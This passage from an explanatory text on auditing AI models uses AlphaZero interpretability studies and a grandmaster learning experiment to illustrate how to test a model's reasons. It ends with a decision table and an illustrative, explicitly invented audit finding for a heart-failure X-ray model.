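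An auditor who judges a model against a trusted reference can mistake a justified difference for an error. Researchers trained a probe to estimate, from AlphaZero's activations, how the conventional chess program Stockfish would score a position. In 12 positions the estimate was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's own score, so an auditor who treated Stockfish as the standard would have recorded 12 errors. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero's network has to account for such captures because its search can stop halfway through an exchange. Stockfish extends its search in these positions, so its scoring formula does not have to account for them.

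Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went on to look for concepts that humans did not have. In any position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred sequence of moves and others that it considers worse. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in the activations that satisfies

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every move *t*

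Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the list of activations at move *t* of the preferred sequence, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the list at the same point in a worse sequence. Among the directions that meet this condition, the method chooses one with few large entries. The direction then represents something that the preferred plan increases. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

The researchers kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero had not yet learned but could learn from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also required that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each concept's direction better than patterns from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

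Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts, which nobody named or described to them. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
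| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small. If the change on each concept was a whole number of puzzles, these results would give a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. Chance would still be an unlikely explanation for the gain, but the result is less certain than the paper implies.

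A bigger weakness is that the study had no comparison group of grandmasters. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less from them. No grandmaster studied random positions, so practice with any of AlphaZero's surprising moves might have helped as much. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge that the study phase may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that.

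In chess, experts could check AlphaZero's reasons as well as its moves. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's new position explains this apparent waste of time, because White is better after a later queen sacrifice if the pawn has advanced but loses if it has not.

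Few professions can run such a test. In chess the rules are fixed, a program can evaluate any altered position within seconds, and centuries of recorded games show what humans already knew. A cardiologist cannot see how the same patient would have fared with denser bones, and may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, and the researchers warn that their descriptions of those concepts may be incomplete. A reason that nobody can put into words might help a doctor recognise a disease, but a judge could not include it in a judgment.

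When someone describes a new concept in words, the description needs its own test. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, score explanations of chess moves by how well the ideas they describe carry over to new positions. Explanations written by leading language models scored surprisingly poorly, often because they described superficial features of the board. The scores nearly tripled when the researchers had the models look for properties that appeared after one move but not after the alternative. A cardiologist who thinks the heart-failure model estimates age could test that claim in the same way, by using it to predict the model's scores on new films.

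### Reaching a decision and writing the finding

The answers to the four questions lead to one of five decisions:

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The signal is stable and permitted, and its failures do little harm | The score only adds scans, and the signal holds at every hospital tested |
| Restrict | The signal is sound for some patients or uses | The hospital uses the score only for patients over 50 |
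| Repair | The developer can remove the signal without creating a worse fault | The developer retrains the model on films with the bones masked |
| Retest | The evidence leaves one of the questions open | Only one hospital has supplied films |
| Reject | The ground is prohibited or the harm is serious, and no repair or restriction works | The score denies operations to older patients |

A repaired model needs a new audit, because it may get the same information from another part of the film. Even ordinary retraining can change a model's reasons. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs of AlphaZero on a well-known chess opening. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly preferred a different reply. Many experts now consider the two replies equally good, though for years they thought one slightly worse. A finding should therefore state the model's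 version and the date of the experts' judgement.

It should also separate the measured effect from its interpretation. "The score falls when the collarbones look denser" reports a measurement, while "the model estimates age" is a hypothesis about it. If the team looked for a signal and did not find it, the finding should say so and give the upper bound for the sample, rather than claim that the model does not use the signal. An invented finding for the heart-failure model might read:

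Finding 3, dated 7 October 2026, is that version 2.4 of the model gives higher heart-failure scores to patients whose collarbones look less dense. When the engineer made the collarbones denser in a random sample of 60 films from this hospital, the score fell by at least 0.05 in 41 films (68%, 95% interval 55% to 80%). An equally large edit to the soft tissue of the shoulder had this effect in 3 films. Of 100 patients under 50 who later developed heart failure, the model flagged 60 from the original films and 72 after the engineer had set the collarbones to an average density. The team has high confidence that the score depends on how dense the collarbones look. It has low confidence that the model uses density to estimate age, because long-term steroid treatment also thins bones and the team did not separate the two. Cardiologist A considers age a sound ground for this score, but Cardiologist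 B objects that physicians already take age into account and would count it twice. The team did not resolve this disagreement. It also did not examine films from other hospitals, films from portable machines, or whether the model obtains the same information from the ribs or spine. The hospital may use the score to offer extra scans to patients aged 50 or over, but not to refuse or delay a scan for anyone. The team will retest the model on films from a second hospital before any wider use, and will repeat the audit when the developer changes the version.
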